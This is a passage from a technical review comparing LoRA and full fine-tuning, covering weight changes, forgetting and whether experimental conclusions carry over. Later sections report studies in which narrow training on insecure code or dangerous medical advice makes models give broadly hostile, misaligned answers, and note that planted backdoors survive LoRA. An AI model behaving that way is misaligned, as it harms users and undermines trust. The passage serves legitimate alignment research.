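| Well-chosen learning rate | Search from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-3}$ | Range wide enough, final choice unpublished |
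| Moderate batch size | 128 for OLMo, 64 for T5 | Probably |

The researchers limited T5's answers to 128 tokens, so the 350,000 Flan examples contain at most 45 million answer tokens. Even rank 64 gives a model of that size several times the capacity it would need to memorise them. OLMo's examples could be up to 2,048 tokens long. Rank 256 would provide enough capacity even if every example reached that limit, and rank 64 would provide enough if the answers averaged less than about 900 tokens. But rank 64 fell short on programming instructions even when it should have been enough according to the rule, so the choice of rank could matter here. The researchers published the range they searched but not the rank and learning rate they chose.

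The batches were larger than 32, the size at which Thinking Machines saw little difference. However, O'Neill and colleagues included batches of 64 in their comparisons, and LoRA still recovered nearly all of the improvement. The OLMo runs also lasted 5,500 steps, while Thinking Machines' 10,000 examples would last only 78 steps at a batch size of 128, so any gap had much more time to close.

Itzhak and colleagues seem to have tested a wide enough range of learning rates. O'Neill and colleagues' best rate for LoRA was $10^{-3}$, the top of that range, with $\alpha$ set to half the rank. Itzhak and colleagues set $\alpha$ to the rank or twice the rank, which makes each correction two to four times stronger and should move the best rate down into the range.

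Their method for choosing among the rates is more doubtful. They dropped weaker settings after 1,000 to 2,000 steps, but their schedule lowers the learning rate gradually over the whole run. If the search runs followed the same schedule, the rate was still fairly close to its peak when they compared the settings. High rates look worse at that stage than at the end of training. In O'Neill and colleagues' tests on an eight-billion-parameter model, LoRA at $10^{-3}$ did clearly better when the rate fell during training than when it stayed constant, while at $10^{-4}$ the constant rate did better. An early comparison could therefore have eliminated the rate that would have performed best by the end of training.

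MMLU was also a poor guide for choosing the rank. When Biderman and colleagues trained on Tulu-2, ranks 16 and 256 had nearly the same MMLU scores, so someone choosing a rank by MMLU could easily pick one that learned less.

Finally, training of the OLMo surrogates may have stopped too early, after about two passes through Tulu-2. In Biderman and colleagues' experiments on the same data, full fine-tuning did best after two passes, but LoRA needed about four. After two passes, the LoRA models trailed full fine-tuning by 0.4 to 1.6 points on MMLU, and after four, the rank-64 model had overtaken it. The OLMo surrogates' shortfall of 1 to 2 points is about what we would expect after two passes, so longer training might have removed it. The T5 surrogates' larger shortfall is weak evidence about LoRA, because those models were also trained on only a small part of Flan.

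## Do the two methods change the model in the same way?

A LoRA surrogate and its reference model can reach the same accuracy through quite different changes to their weights. The difference matters if it affects something the accuracy test doesn't measure, such as forgetting, the loss of abilities the model had before fine-tuning. In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) compared the weight matrices of LoRA and fully fine-tuned models that perform about equally well. They found a consistent difference and linked it to forgetting.

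Their main tool is singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into a sum of simple parts:

$$W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{\top}$$

Each part takes the input's component along one direction, $v_i$, multiplies it by the singular value $\sigma_i$, and outputs the result along another direction, $u_i$. The input directions are perpendicular to each other, and so are the output directions. Sorting the parts by singular value, largest first, puts the layer's strongest effects first.

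### Intruder dimensions

Under full fine-tuning, a layer's strongest directions stayed almost the same, with small changes in angle and strength. The LoRA models also had strong directions that resembled nothing in the pretrained matrix. Shuttleworth and colleagues call these intruder dimensions. An output direction $y$ of the fine-tuned matrix is an intruder if

$$\max_i |\cos(y, u_i)| < \varepsilon$$

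where the $u_i$ are the output directions of the pretrained matrix and $\varepsilon$ is a chosen threshold, such as 0.5. The cosine is 1 for two identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. To count the intruders in a model:

1. Decompose each weight matrix before and after fine-tuning.
2. Take the strongest output directions of the fine-tuned matrix, usually the top ten.
3. Compare each of them with every output direction of the pretrained matrix, and keep the highest similarity.
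4. Count the direction as an intruder if even this similarity is below $\varepsilon$.
5. Add up the counts for all the matrices.

A direction can have low similarity to every old direction, even though the old ones together span the whole space. For example, in a space of 4,096 dimensions, an equal mixture of all the old directions has a similarity of only $1/\sqrt{4096}$, or about 0.016, to each of them.

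Shuttleworth and colleagues examined the Llama 2-7B models that Biderman and colleagues had trained on mathematics and code. They found intruders at LoRA ranks up to 256, but none in a mathematics model with rank 2048. They also trained RoBERTa-base, a much smaller model, on six classification tasks, and found intruders at ranks up to 16. The fully fine-tuned models had almost none among their ten strongest directions, even with $\varepsilon$ as high as 0.6 to 0.9. But for Llama 2 trained on code, LoRA and full fine-tuning looked similar once the count included weaker directions. In RoBERTa, changing the seed made almost no difference to the number of intruders.

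### Why full fine-tuning avoids them

Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *The Intruder Threshold*, explain the difference by how concentrated the weight change is. A strong change in one new direction can displace the matrix's existing directions, while a change of similar total size spread over many directions only adjusts them. They calculate a threshold $\bar\theta$ for each layer from the singular values of its pretrained matrix. An intruder should appear when LoRA's correction, multiplied by a factor $s$, reaches

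$$s^* = \frac{\bar\theta}{(\alpha/r)\,\sigma_1(BA)}$$

where $\sigma_1(BA)$ is the largest singular value of $BA$. The trained model uses $s = 1$, so an $s^*$ below 1 predicts an intruder in that layer.

The prediction was within a factor of two of the measured value for 82% of layers, but using each model's median measured value for all its layers would achieve 83%. However, the median requires measuring the layers first and can't identify which are most at risk. The formula distinguishes layers by risk, and it separated those with intruders from those without fairly well.

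In Xie and Alanwar's experiments, full fine-tuning spread the weight change over roughly 385 directions in Qwen2.5-7B and 345 in Llama-3.1-8B. The strongest new direction typically reached less than 1% of the threshold. LoRA could cross the threshold because it concentrated a comparable amount of change in far fewer directions.

### Forgetting

Shuttleworth and colleagues measured forgetting by testing how well the fine-tuned models still predicted text like their pretraining data. For RoBERTa, they compared checkpoints from LoRA runs on the same task with different learning rates. The number of intruders had a rank correlation of 0.971 with the loss on this text, but no significant correlation with accuracy on the task. In Llama 2-7B, the correlation with forgetting was 0.59. Many of the RoBERTa checkpoints came from the same runs, so the number of intruders and the loss could both have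 risen because training continued. The correlation alone is therefore weak evidence that intruders cause forgetting.

To test for a causal effect, the researchers weakened the strongest intruder in each matrix after training:

$$W_{\text{new}} = W_0 + \Delta W + (\lambda - 1)\,\sigma_i u_i v_i^{\top}$$

Here $W_0$ is the pretrained matrix, $\Delta W$ is the change from fine-tuning, and the last term uses the intruder's own directions and singular value. Setting $\lambda$ to 1 changes nothing and setting it to 0 removes the intruder. The table gives the percentage changes in task accuracy and in forgetting for Llama 2-7B:

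| Training data and rank | Accuracy, $\lambda = 0.3$ | Forgetting, $\lambda = 0.3$ | Accuracy, $\lambda = 0.7$ | Forgetting, $\lambda = 0.7$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 16 | -15.0% | -46.5% | -2.7% | -28.2% |
| Mathematics, 64 | -5.8% | -29.1% | +0.3% | -14.2% |
| Mathematics, 256 | -0.1% | -33.3% | +0.5% | -15.5% |
| Code, 16 | -1.6% | -37.5% | -0.1% | -13.2% |
| Code, 64 | -5.0% | -12.7% | +0.3% | -4.3% |
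| Code, 256 | -4.3% | -12.8% | -0.9% | -7.0% |

Weakening the intruders worked best in the mathematics model with rank 256, where it reduced forgetting by a third with almost no loss of accuracy. At rank 16, the same intervention reduced accuracy by 15%, so at least some intruders contain much of what the model learned. Weakening them less gave a better trade-off. In RoBERTa, the researchers also weakened pretrained directions that were about as strong as the intruders, and forgetting increased, so the benefit doesn't come from weakening just any strong direction.

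Xie and Alanwar's experiments support the causal claim. They doubled the strength of a LoRA correction to Mistral-7B, but applied it only in the layers it pushed past their thresholds. The model's perplexity on ordinary text (a measure of prediction error, where lower is better) rose from 4.9 to 9,340. A correction of the same total size in the other layers raised it to only 39. In Qwen and Llama, the contrast was only about 1.5 to 1. Counting intruders is also a fairly crude measure. *VeFA* (2025) reports that a layer with a moderate number of them can still have a large share of its weight change in those directions.

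### When LoRA forgets more

Full fine-tuning usually causes more forgetting than LoRA, even though it produces almost no intruders. Biderman and colleagues found this on code and mathematics, but LoRA also learned less in many of their experiments. Shuttleworth and colleagues later found the same pattern in RoBERTa models with nearly equal task accuracy, so weaker learning can't be the whole explanation. Intruders cause some of LoRA's forgetting, but full fine-tuning can cause forgetting by changing existing directions.

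A high learning rate can reverse the pattern. In the RoBERTa experiments, LoRA runs with different learning rates reached similar task accuracy, but those with the highest rates had more intruders and forgot more than full fine-tuning. When Xie and Alanwar trained Mistral-7B on mathematics with LoRA at rank 256, halving the learning rate reduced the share of layers with intruders from 91% to 27% and the rise in perplexity from 4.71 to 1.12. Accuracy on GSM8K was 68.8% at the lower rate and 64.6% at the higher one, but on 500 problems that difference could be due to chance, so GSM8K alone gave little reason to prefer either model.

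The choice of $\alpha$ also affects how LoRA changes the model. Shuttleworth and colleagues compared $\alpha = 2r$ with a fixed $\alpha$ of 8 and found about the same task accuracy, but with the fixed value even high-rank models had intruders and forgot more. Their weight changes also used little of the available rank. Effective rank estimates how many directions a weight change uses, and at a nominal rank of 768 it stayed below 50 with $\alpha = 8$ but appeared always to exceed 100 with $\alpha = 2r$. With full fine-tuning, it consistently exceeded 400. Thinking Machines recommends a fixed $\alpha$ of 32, but its experiments measured how well models learned rather than what they forgot.

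LoRA can also do worse when a model learns several tasks one after another. Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa on six tasks, permanently adding each task's LoRA correction to the weights before starting the next task. At every rank, LoRA lost performance on earlier tasks faster than full fine-tuning did, and the loss was fastest at low ranks. Intruders accumulated as each task added its own.

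*Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (Pandey, 2026) reports the opposite for BERT, a similar model, trained on four tasks in succession. Accuracy on earlier tasks fell by an average of 19.9 points with full fine-tuning and 0.6 points with LoRA. LoRA may have forgotten less mainly because it had learned less. Pandey used the same learning rate for both methods and applied LoRA at rank 8 only to parts of the attention layers, and full fine-tuning still finished with higher average accuracy, 64.5% against 59.5%. At the same rank, Shuttleworth and colleagues used a learning rate 7.5 times as high and applied LoRA to nearly all the layers. Whether LoRA protects earlier training therefore depends on how strongly the researcher trains it, which matters for a surrogate that goes through several stages of training.

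### Do the outputs stay closer to the base model?

*A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning* (Ghosh, Evuru et al., 2024) provides the clearest early evidence about outputs. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 and other models on instruction datasets of 1,000 to 326,000 examples, including Tulu-2, then had each fine-tuned model answer a set of questions. For each token in an answer, they gave the base model the question and the preceding tokens, and checked how highly it ranked the token the fine-tuned model had produced. They called a token unshifted if the base model ranked it first, marginal if second or third, and shifted if lower.

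The LoRA models mostly chose tokens that the base model would also have chosen, and training on more data hardly changed this. Their differences from the base model were concentrated in the first 5% of each sentence and often involved stylistic words, such as "However". Full fine-tuning changed token choices much more, throughout the sentence. It also led models to copy material from the instruction data into answers where it didn't belong. Human experts traced 87% of 1,000 false or unhelpful phrases from fully fine-tuned models to related examples in the training data, compared with 13.9% of 500 such phrases from LoRA models.

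Ghosh and colleagues concluded that LoRA instruction tuning teaches a model how to begin a response but adds no knowledge or skill. Later work gives good reason to doubt that this is true in general. Ghosh and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.00005 for both methods, although LoRA needs a much higher rate than full fine-tuning. They used rank 8 and saw no substantial change at ranks from 2 to 32, but when Biderman and colleagues trained LoRA models on Tulu-2, GSM8K scores kept rising up to rank 256. Ghosh and colleagues' LoRA models probably stayed close to the base model partly because they were undertrained.

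Even so, other studies also find that LoRA preserves more of the earlier model. Shuttleworth and colleagues saw this when the two methods reached equal accuracy, and *Why LoRA Fails to Forget* (2026) reports that backdoors (hidden responses to a trigger) planted before fine-tuning often survive LoRA but fade more under full fine-tuning. It is still uncertain how much closer a well-tuned, high-rank LoRA model stays to the base model than a fully fine-tuned one does after instruction tuning.

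### How far the weights move

The size of the weight change is a poor substitute for this evidence because it varies widely with the training setup. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports that full fine-tuning moved the weights about 3,000 times as far as LoRA after one step, but only 250 times as far after 256 steps. LoRA starts slowly because its matrix $B$ begins at zero, so a ratio from early in training exaggerates the eventual difference.

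*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) reports a much smaller ratio. In reinforcement learning on mathematics, LoRA moved the weights about one-seventh as much as full fine-tuning did, relative to their original size. But the LoRA model had 32 billion parameters in a 4-bit format and was measured after 100 steps, while the fully fine-tuned model had 14 billion parameters in a 16-bit format and had trained for 200 steps. Any of these differences could account for some of the gap, so the factor of seven is not a reliable estimate of LoRA's effect.

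The ratio may not apply to instruction tuning either. In *Spectral and Subspace Dynamics of LoRA in Supervised Fine-Tuning and Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained eight Llama and Qwen models with LoRA, using both reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning, the method used in instruction tuning. Reinforcement learning concentrated the weight change in fewer directions at every learning rate they tried, while supervised fine-tuning spread it out at moderate rates. They traced the difference to a step in reinforcement learning that subtracts the average reward of a group of answers from each answer's reward.

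It is more certain where each method changes the weights. LoRA changes only the layers the researcher applies it to. Verma did not apply it to the embedding layer, which turns tokens into vectors, or the output layer, which turns vectors into token probabilities, so neither changed. Full fine-tuning changed both. It also reduced a 14-billion-parameter model's score on AIME, a mathematics competition, from 0.458 to 0.222, while a LoRA model in the same size class scored 0.467. Verma attributes the drop to the changes in these two layers, but did not test this by freezing them during full fine-tuning.

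Itzhak and colleagues applied LoRA only to the attention and feed-forward layers, so their surrogates also kept the pretrained embedding and output layers. Nobody has tested whether this affects the bias scores.

### Could LoRA exaggerate the role of pretraining?

A simple model shows how much a surrogate that stays too close to the pretrained model could distort the comparison between pretraining and instruction data. Suppose a model's bias score is

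$$b = p + s\,t$$

where $p$ comes from pretraining, $t$ is the effect of the instruction data under full fine-tuning, and $s$ is the share of that effect that LoRA reproduces. Suppose also that two pretrained models differ by 0.2 in $p$ and two datasets differ by 0.2 in $t$. Under full fine-tuning, $s$ is 1 and the two influences are equal. If LoRA reproduces only half the effect, the datasets differ by 0.1, and pretraining appears to matter twice as much as the data. Repeating the runs with more seeds would not remove this error.

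Belief bias scores allow a rough comparison of the two methods, because Itzhak and colleagues published them for the untuned models. Full fine-tuning moved OLMo's score from 0.04 to -0.32, while the surrogates trained on the same data averaged -0.20, a shift 67% as large. Full fine-tuning moved T5's score from -0.03 to 0.50, but its surrogates averaged 0.10, a shift only 25% as large. On MMLU, by contrast, both sets of surrogates recovered more than 85% of the improvement from full fine-tuning.

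This comparison probably makes the surrogates look worse than they are. The researchers chose belief bias partly because the reference models had strong, opposite scores, and a score selected for being extreme is likely to be less extreme in another training run. The T5 surrogates were also trained on only a small sample of Flan. A single value of $s$ can't describe the OLMo results, because on some biases, such as the endowment effect, the surrogates had strong scores where the reference model had almost none. The T5 surrogates may have stayed too close to pretraining, but the OLMo surrogates seem to differ from their reference model with no such consistent pattern. Given the results from the fully fine-tuned Llama and Mistral models, LoRA is unlikely to fully explain why the models group by pretraining, though it may have strengthened the grouping.

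### Are ranks of 64 to 512 high enough?

Itzhak and colleagues cite Shuttleworth and colleagues to justify using high-rank LoRA as a close approximation to full fine-tuning. The cited experiments support using a high rank, but don't show that ranks of 64 to 512, the range Itzhak and colleagues used, are high enough. Llama 2-7B still had intruders at rank 256. They were gone at rank 2,048, which is half the width of a 4,096-wide matrix, while ranks of 64 to 512 are only 1.6% to 12.5% of that width. For T5-11B, rank 512 is half the maximum, because the model's matrices are only 1,024 wide on their shorter side.

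Raising the rank doesn't always reduce intruders, either. In Xie and Alanwar's Mistral-7B experiments, the share of matrices with intruders rose from 49% to 91% as they increased the rank from 8 to 256, with $\alpha$ set to twice the rank. This seems to contradict the RoBERTa results, where high ranks had few or no intruders. The learning rate may explain the difference. Shuttleworth and colleagues kept the product of $\alpha$ and the learning rate constant, so they trained their rank-64 models at one sixty-fourth of the learning rate they used at rank 1. Some of the benefit they saw at high rank may have come from the lower learning rate.

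Results from related models are more encouraging. At rank 256, Xie and Alanwar found no intruders in OLMo-2-7B, the successor to the OLMo model in the bias study. In FLAN-T5-XL, a smaller relative of T5-11B, only 1% to 4% of matrices had them at the ranks tested. But Xie and Alanwar trained for only 1,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.0002, while the surrogates were trained for much longer and possibly at a higher rate. Longer training and higher learning rates tend to produce more intruders.

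Itzhak and colleagues set $\alpha$ to the rank or twice the rank, which is close to the setting that worked better for Shuttleworth and colleagues. The surrogates and their base models are public, so another researcher could count the intruder dimensions directly, without training data or further training.

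## Do experiments on LoRA models reach the same conclusions?

The differences between LoRA and full fine-tuning matter to a researcher only if they change the answer to the research question. An experiment on LoRA models can reach the right conclusion even if its scores are too low. The most direct test is to run the same experiment with both methods and compare the conclusions. This is expensive, so some of the available comparisons are small checks in an appendix. Across all the comparisons, the results range from close agreement to opposite answers.

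### Traces of narrow training

In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues compared models before and after narrow fine-tuning. They ran both versions of each model on 10,000 passages of ordinary text and recorded the activations (the numbers that pass between layers) at the first five tokens. They averaged the change in activations and turned it into words, for example by adding it to the model's activations while the model wrote. One model had learned false advice about baking cakes, such as using butter straight from the freezer. Its change in activations produced culinary vocabulary, although the passages had nothing to do with cakes.

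An AI agent that had these results and could ask the models up to five questions identified the general subject of the training for 91% of 33 models. The best agent without these results identified it for 39%, even though it could ask 50 questions.

Most of the 33 models used LoRA, so the traces could have been a side effect of low-rank training. To check, Minder and colleagues retrained three small models, with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, using full fine-tuning on three sets of false facts. The traces appeared again and were slightly stronger. In the fully fine-tuned Gemma model, words related to the training data were readable from the activations alone, without subtracting the original model's activations. This is good evidence that LoRA does not create the traces. It is weaker evidence of how strong they would be in larger models or with other kinds of training data.

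*Reference-Based Bias Detection in LLMs via Relative Representations of Hidden States* (2026) reports a similar result for bias. It tests whether shifts in a model's activations after fine-tuning track changes in how biased its answers are. This relationship held under full fine-tuning and was still visible in LoRA models from three families.

### Many small effects

Results from LoRA and full fine-tuning agree less completely when a study measures hundreds of small effects. In *Donors and Recipients*, Dymkiewicz, Vulić and colleagues (2025) studied how training on one task in one language affects a model's other abilities. They used four benchmarks in eleven languages, which gives 44 combinations, or cells. In each run, they trained on a few hundred examples from one cell, then measured the change in accuracy on all 44.

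The main experiments used LoRA at rank 32. To check the method, Dymkiewicz and colleagues repeated part of the study with full fine-tuning, using three models, two training tasks and three training languages. They compared the change in each cell under the two methods:

- The changes had a correlation of about 0.83.
- LoRA's average change was only 0.04 percentage points lower than full fine-tuning's.
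- The changes had the same direction in only about 67% of cells.

These figures are compatible because most of the changes are tiny. In the main experiments, the median change on a different task was 0.17 points, less than the 0.25 points that one question is worth on these 400-question tests. The direction of such a small change is close to random, but small changes have little effect on a correlation, which depends mostly on the large ones.

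A simple example gives nearly the same numbers. Suppose a third of the cells have real changes that are identical under both methods, with variance $\sigma^2$. The other two thirds have only random changes, independent between the methods and a third as large. All the changes are centred on zero. The real changes always agree in direction and the random ones agree half the time, so total agreement is

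$$\frac{1}{3} + \frac{2}{3}\times\frac{1}{2} = 67\%$$

and the correlation is

$$\frac{\frac{1}{3}\sigma^2}{\frac{1}{3}\sigma^2 + \frac{2}{3}\left(\frac{\sigma}{3}\right)^2} = 0.82$$

The random changes favour each method equally often, so the average difference is about zero. If all the changes followed one bell curve centred on zero, a correlation of 0.83 would imply agreement in about 81% of cells. The observed agreement is 67%, which suggests a few large effects among many negligible ones. Changes of exactly zero could also lower the figure, depending on how the researchers counted them.

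The main conclusions of *Donors and Recipients* are about averages. For example, training on a task in one language helps with the same task in other languages more reliably than it helps with different tasks. These conclusions probably hold for full fine-tuning too. It is much less safe to assume that a result for one combination of tasks and languages will hold, such as whether training on French science questions helps with general knowledge in Bengali.

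Dymkiewicz and colleagues call LoRA an essentially unbiased approximation to full fine-tuning. This is reasonable for the average change, but their results on rank suggest it may not hold for the damage training causes. When they raised the rank from 32 to 128, the average gain rose only from 0.82 to 0.92 points, but the share of cells that lost at least one point of accuracy rose from 7.7% to 18.8%. They do not report this share for full fine-tuning. They also raised $\alpha$ with the rank while keeping the learning rate fixed, so stronger updates, rather than rank itself, may have caused some of the extra damage.

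The comparison has two other weaknesses. Both methods used the same learning rate, although LoRA usually needs a much higher one. There was also no second full fine-tuning run, so it is hard to say whether a correlation of 0.83 is low. Results at ranks 32 and 64 had a correlation of 0.91 with each other, but only about 0.71 with results at rank 128. Changing the rank can therefore alter individual results at least as much as switching to full fine-tuning does.

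### When insecure code misaligns a model

The clearest disagreement concerns emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow set of harmful examples makes it behave badly on unrelated subjects. Betley and colleagues discovered it by training models to write code with security flaws. After this training, about 20% of GPT-4o's answers to questions unrelated to code were misaligned, including some that were hostile or misogynistic.

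In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt tested whether this depends on the training method. They trained the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-32B on 6,000 ordinary coding requests, each answered with insecure code and no mention of its flaws. For each version, they also trained a control on 6,000 examples with secure code.

The LoRA and fully fine-tuned models started from the same weights and used the same examples, prompt format, batch size and number of steps. The researchers applied LoRA at rank 32 to all the linear layers, using a variant that divides the correction by the square root of the rank instead of the rank itself. They asked each model eight open questions unrelated to code and collected 100 answers to each. Another language model scored the answers, and an answer counted as misaligned if it was coherent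 but had a very low alignment score. One researcher rated 200 answers without seeing these scores and agreed with the verdict on 176.

The table gives the percentage of all answers that were misaligned, pooled over four seeds:

| Starting model | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned | 3.41% | 0.34% |
| Pretrained only | 1.84% | 0.06% |

With LoRA, the instruction-tuned model exceeded its secure-code control by 3.31 points (95% interval 0.84 to 6.28). With full fine-tuning, it exceeded its control by 0.16 points (95% interval -0.06 to 0.47). The intervals do not overlap, which is stronger evidence that the methods disagree than one result being significant and the other not. From these differences, a researcher using LoRA would conclude that this dataset causes broad misalignment in Qwen2.5-32B, while one using full fine-tuning would find little or no effect.

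The conclusion can also depend on the seed. With the instruction-tuned model, LoRA's five seeds gave 4.75%, 5.12%, 5.50%, 2.88% and 0.12%. (The table omits the first, which served as the reference run for other experiments.) Full fine-tuning never exceeded 0.75%. Someone who trained only the fifth seed would have found almost no misalignment with either method.

### Could the training settings explain the gap?

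The main comparison used different training programs and hardware for the two methods, and full fine-tuning had twice LoRA's learning rate. Drake and Eberstadt therefore repeated the LoRA run with full fine-tuning's program, optimiser and learning rate. This control used only one seed, but LoRA still produced 28 misaligned answers out of 800 (3.50%), against one (0.12%) for full fine-tuning.

Alderete and colleagues showed with their safety classifiers that using the same learning rate for LoRA and full fine-tuning does not guarantee a fair comparison. But Drake and Eberstadt also tried full fine-tuning at rates from 0.000003 to 0.00005, and no setting gave more than seven misaligned answers out of 800. At the lowest rate, full fine-tuning gave six misaligned answers and reached about the same training loss as LoRA did in the matched program.

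A more serious complication is that the fully fine-tuned model often answered general questions with code. In the main setting, 702 of its 800 answers were code and only 87 were coherent prose, and the misalignment score effectively applies to prose. Counting only coherent prose narrows the gap:

| Method | Learning rate | Coherent prose answers | Misaligned share of these |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 32 | 0.00001 | about 620 | 6.1% |
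| Full fine-tuning | 0.00002 | 87 | 1.1% |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.00001 | 429 | 1.6% |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.000003 | 196 | 3.1% |

These runs all used the same seed. By this count, LoRA's rate is two to six times that of full fine-tuning, rather than ten times. At the lowest learning rate, chance could almost explain the difference. At 0.00001, the fully fine-tuned model wrote plenty of prose and still had a much lower rate, so the code answers cannot explain the whole gap. That model also gave seven misaligned answers, while its secure-code control gave one, so full fine-tuning may have a small effect too.

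### Higher rank, less misalignment

As the rank increased, LoRA's results moved closer to those of full fine-tuning. With one seed and a learning rate of 0.00001, the share of misaligned answers was 10.4% at rank 1, 7.4% at rank 8, 5.1% at rank 32 and 1.3% at rank 64. Misalignment within coherent prose also fell, from 15.8% to 3.1%, so the amount of prose the models wrote does not fully explain the difference.

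But rank was not the only influence. Drake and Eberstadt had predicted that rank 1 would cause more misalignment than rank 64 at every learning rate they tested. This was wrong at the lowest rate. Sorting the six runs by their final training loss makes the pattern easier to see:

| Rank | Learning rate | Final loss | Misaligned, all answers | Misaligned, coherent prose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000003 | 0.254 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
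| 1 | 0.00001 | 0.198 | 10.4% | 15.8% |
| 1 | 0.00003 | 0.179 | 3.8% | 19.6% |
| 64 | 0.000003 | 0.155 | 5.1% | 8.1% |
| 64 | 0.00001 | 0.145 | 1.3% | 3.1% |
| 64 | 0.00003 | 0.142 | 0.6% | 1.7% |

The rank-1 model with the highest loss had not learned to write code, let alone insecure code. As the loss fell, misalignment in prose rose sharply and then declined. So a LoRA model may be most misaligned when it has partly learned the task, and a higher rank may help mainly because the model learns the task more completely. The researchers describe the series as showing the combined effect of rank and learning rate.

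The pattern did not appear in smaller models. At 7 and 14 billion parameters, at most about 2% of the LoRA models' answers were misaligned at any rank, although the researchers tested only one seed and one learning rate at each size. In a single-seed comparison on the 32-billion-parameter coding version of Qwen2.5, LoRA gave more misaligned answers than full fine-tuning (16 of 400 versus 1 of 160), as in the main result. Nobody has yet tested whether the two methods disagree in this way outside the Qwen2.5 family.

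### A shortcut through a bad persona

Drake and Eberstadt think LoRA strengthens a persona the model already has instead of learning a new skill. Earlier research found that language models have an internal direction associated with a generally malicious persona. Moving the activations along this direction makes insecure code slightly easier to predict, which reduces the training loss. If a low-rank correction lacks the capacity to learn insecure code as a separate skill, strengthening the persona may be the easier way to reduce the loss, but it also affects answers to unrelated questions. Full fine-tuning has enough freedom to learn the narrow skill directly.

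Their experiments give good evidence that such a direction contributes to the misalignment. They found the direction by comparing a model's activations on misaligned and aligned answers, then added it to another model that shared only its pretraining. This raised misalignment to 2.83%, compared with about 1.1% for random directions. They also removed the direction from the model's activations throughout LoRA training, then tested the model without removing it. Across three seeds, 0.75% to 1.62% of answers were misaligned. When they removed a random direction instead, the rate was 4.38% to 6.00%.

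Changing the apparent purpose of the examples was even more effective. The researchers added a note to the training prompts that presented the insecure code as a legitimate security exercise the user had requested. The LoRA models then gave no misaligned answers out of 800 with any of three seeds. This fits the explanation, since training on code that is a reasonable response to the request should be less likely to give a model a malicious persona.

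The claim about capacity is weaker. LoRA trains about 8.4 million parameters per unit of rank in Qwen2.5-32B, and the dataset contains at most 6.1 million tokens. By Thinking Machines' rule, even rank 1 has more than enough capacity to memorise the data. Low rank could still make the skill harder to learn within 750 steps, which would fit the higher losses at rank 1, but that is different from lacking capacity.

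Full fine-tuning also did not learn the examples better than LoRA. In the matched program, its final loss was 0.20 to 0.22, while LoRA's was 0.16 to 0.17. If extra capacity had let it find a better solution, we would expect its loss to be lower. At the start of training, the persona was also nearly as useful for predicting secure code as insecure code. The slope of the loss along the persona direction was -0.37 for secure code and -0.52 for insecure code, so the shortcut is not very specific to the flawed examples.

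The activation measurements support a difference between the methods, but whether LoRA moved the instruction-tuned model towards the persona or away from it depended on which answers were used. On the answers used to find the persona direction, LoRA moved the model towards the persona and full fine-tuning moved it away. On an independent set of answers, both methods moved the model away, and full fine-tuning moved it further.

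Overall, the persona probably explains much of LoRA's misalignment, but it is still unclear why full fine-tuning avoids it.

### Bad medical advice misaligns both models

LoRA and full fine-tuning gave similar results when the training data was openly harmful. Drake and Eberstadt trained the same models on about 7,000 health questions answered with dangerous advice. For the instruction-tuned model, 25.1% of answers to the general questions were misaligned after LoRA and 22.1% after full fine-tuning. After training on good medical advice, no more than 1% were misaligned with either method. These results come from a single seed, but the effects are large.

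The researchers suggest this is because harmful advice is closer to general misalignment than insecure code is, so learning the advice produces misalignment even without a shortcut. They used this explanation to predict the LoRA result before measuring it. However, their direct measure of closeness only weakly distinguishes medical advice from code, and how openly harmful the examples are doesn't fully explain the difference either. With full fine-tuning, reckless advice about extreme sports caused only 6.4% misalignment, although another model rated it more openly harmful than the medical advice.

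With both LoRA and full fine-tuning, bad medical advice causes more misalignment than insecure code. The two methods lead to different conclusions about whether insecure code causes any appreciable misalignment in this model, and the LoRA result would be misleading. A study that only ranks datasets could still reach the right conclusion with LoRA, even though one of its scores is ten times too high.

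### Refusals, toxicity and side effects

Studies of refusal training find that LoRA and full fine-tuning differ in their side effects. Training a reasoning model to refuse harmful requests can reduce its reasoning ability, which researchers call the safety tax. *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) compares LoRA with full fine-tuning on harmful questions paired with refusals and reports that LoRA avoids this loss. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) also finds that LoRA improves safety with negligible loss of general performance. These results fit the evidence that LoRA usually causes less forgetting than full fine-tuning.

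This is an advantage for someone deploying a model, but a researcher who used LoRA to estimate how much capability a model loses from refusal training under full fine-tuning would probably underestimate the loss. The size of the error probably depends on the learning rate. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* uses a rate ten times higher for LoRA than for full fine-tuning, in line with the usual advice, and warns that too high a rate causes severe forgetting under full fine-tuning.

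Experiments that use LoRA can also underestimate how well full fine-tuning removes unwanted behaviour. According to *Low-rank finetuning for LLMs* (2024), LoRA models keep some of the base model's toxicity and bias, and come closer to fully fine-tuned models as the rank rises. Backdoors planted before fine-tuning also tend to survive LoRA more often than full fine-tuning.

Some apparent disagreements about safety may come from the evaluation. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) trained four models with LoRA and tested them on 1,840 unsafe requests. Models trained on multiple-choice or yes-or-no questions often replied to these requests with a single letter or word. Llama Guard, a widely used safety classifier, labelled many of these meaningless replies unsafe. Llama Guard and a second classifier, which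 measures compliance, could also lead to different conclusions about the same models.

They did not train any models with full fine-tuning, but the problem applies to any comparison of the two methods. If one method damages a model's ability to write sentences, the classifier may score the loss of coherence as a difference in safety. *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* uses a version of Llama Guard as its judge, so its safety scores are easier to trust if both models still give coherent answers. In the insecure-code experiment, the bias instead made models look more aligned, because answers in code could not count as misaligned.

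### Which conclusions have carried over?

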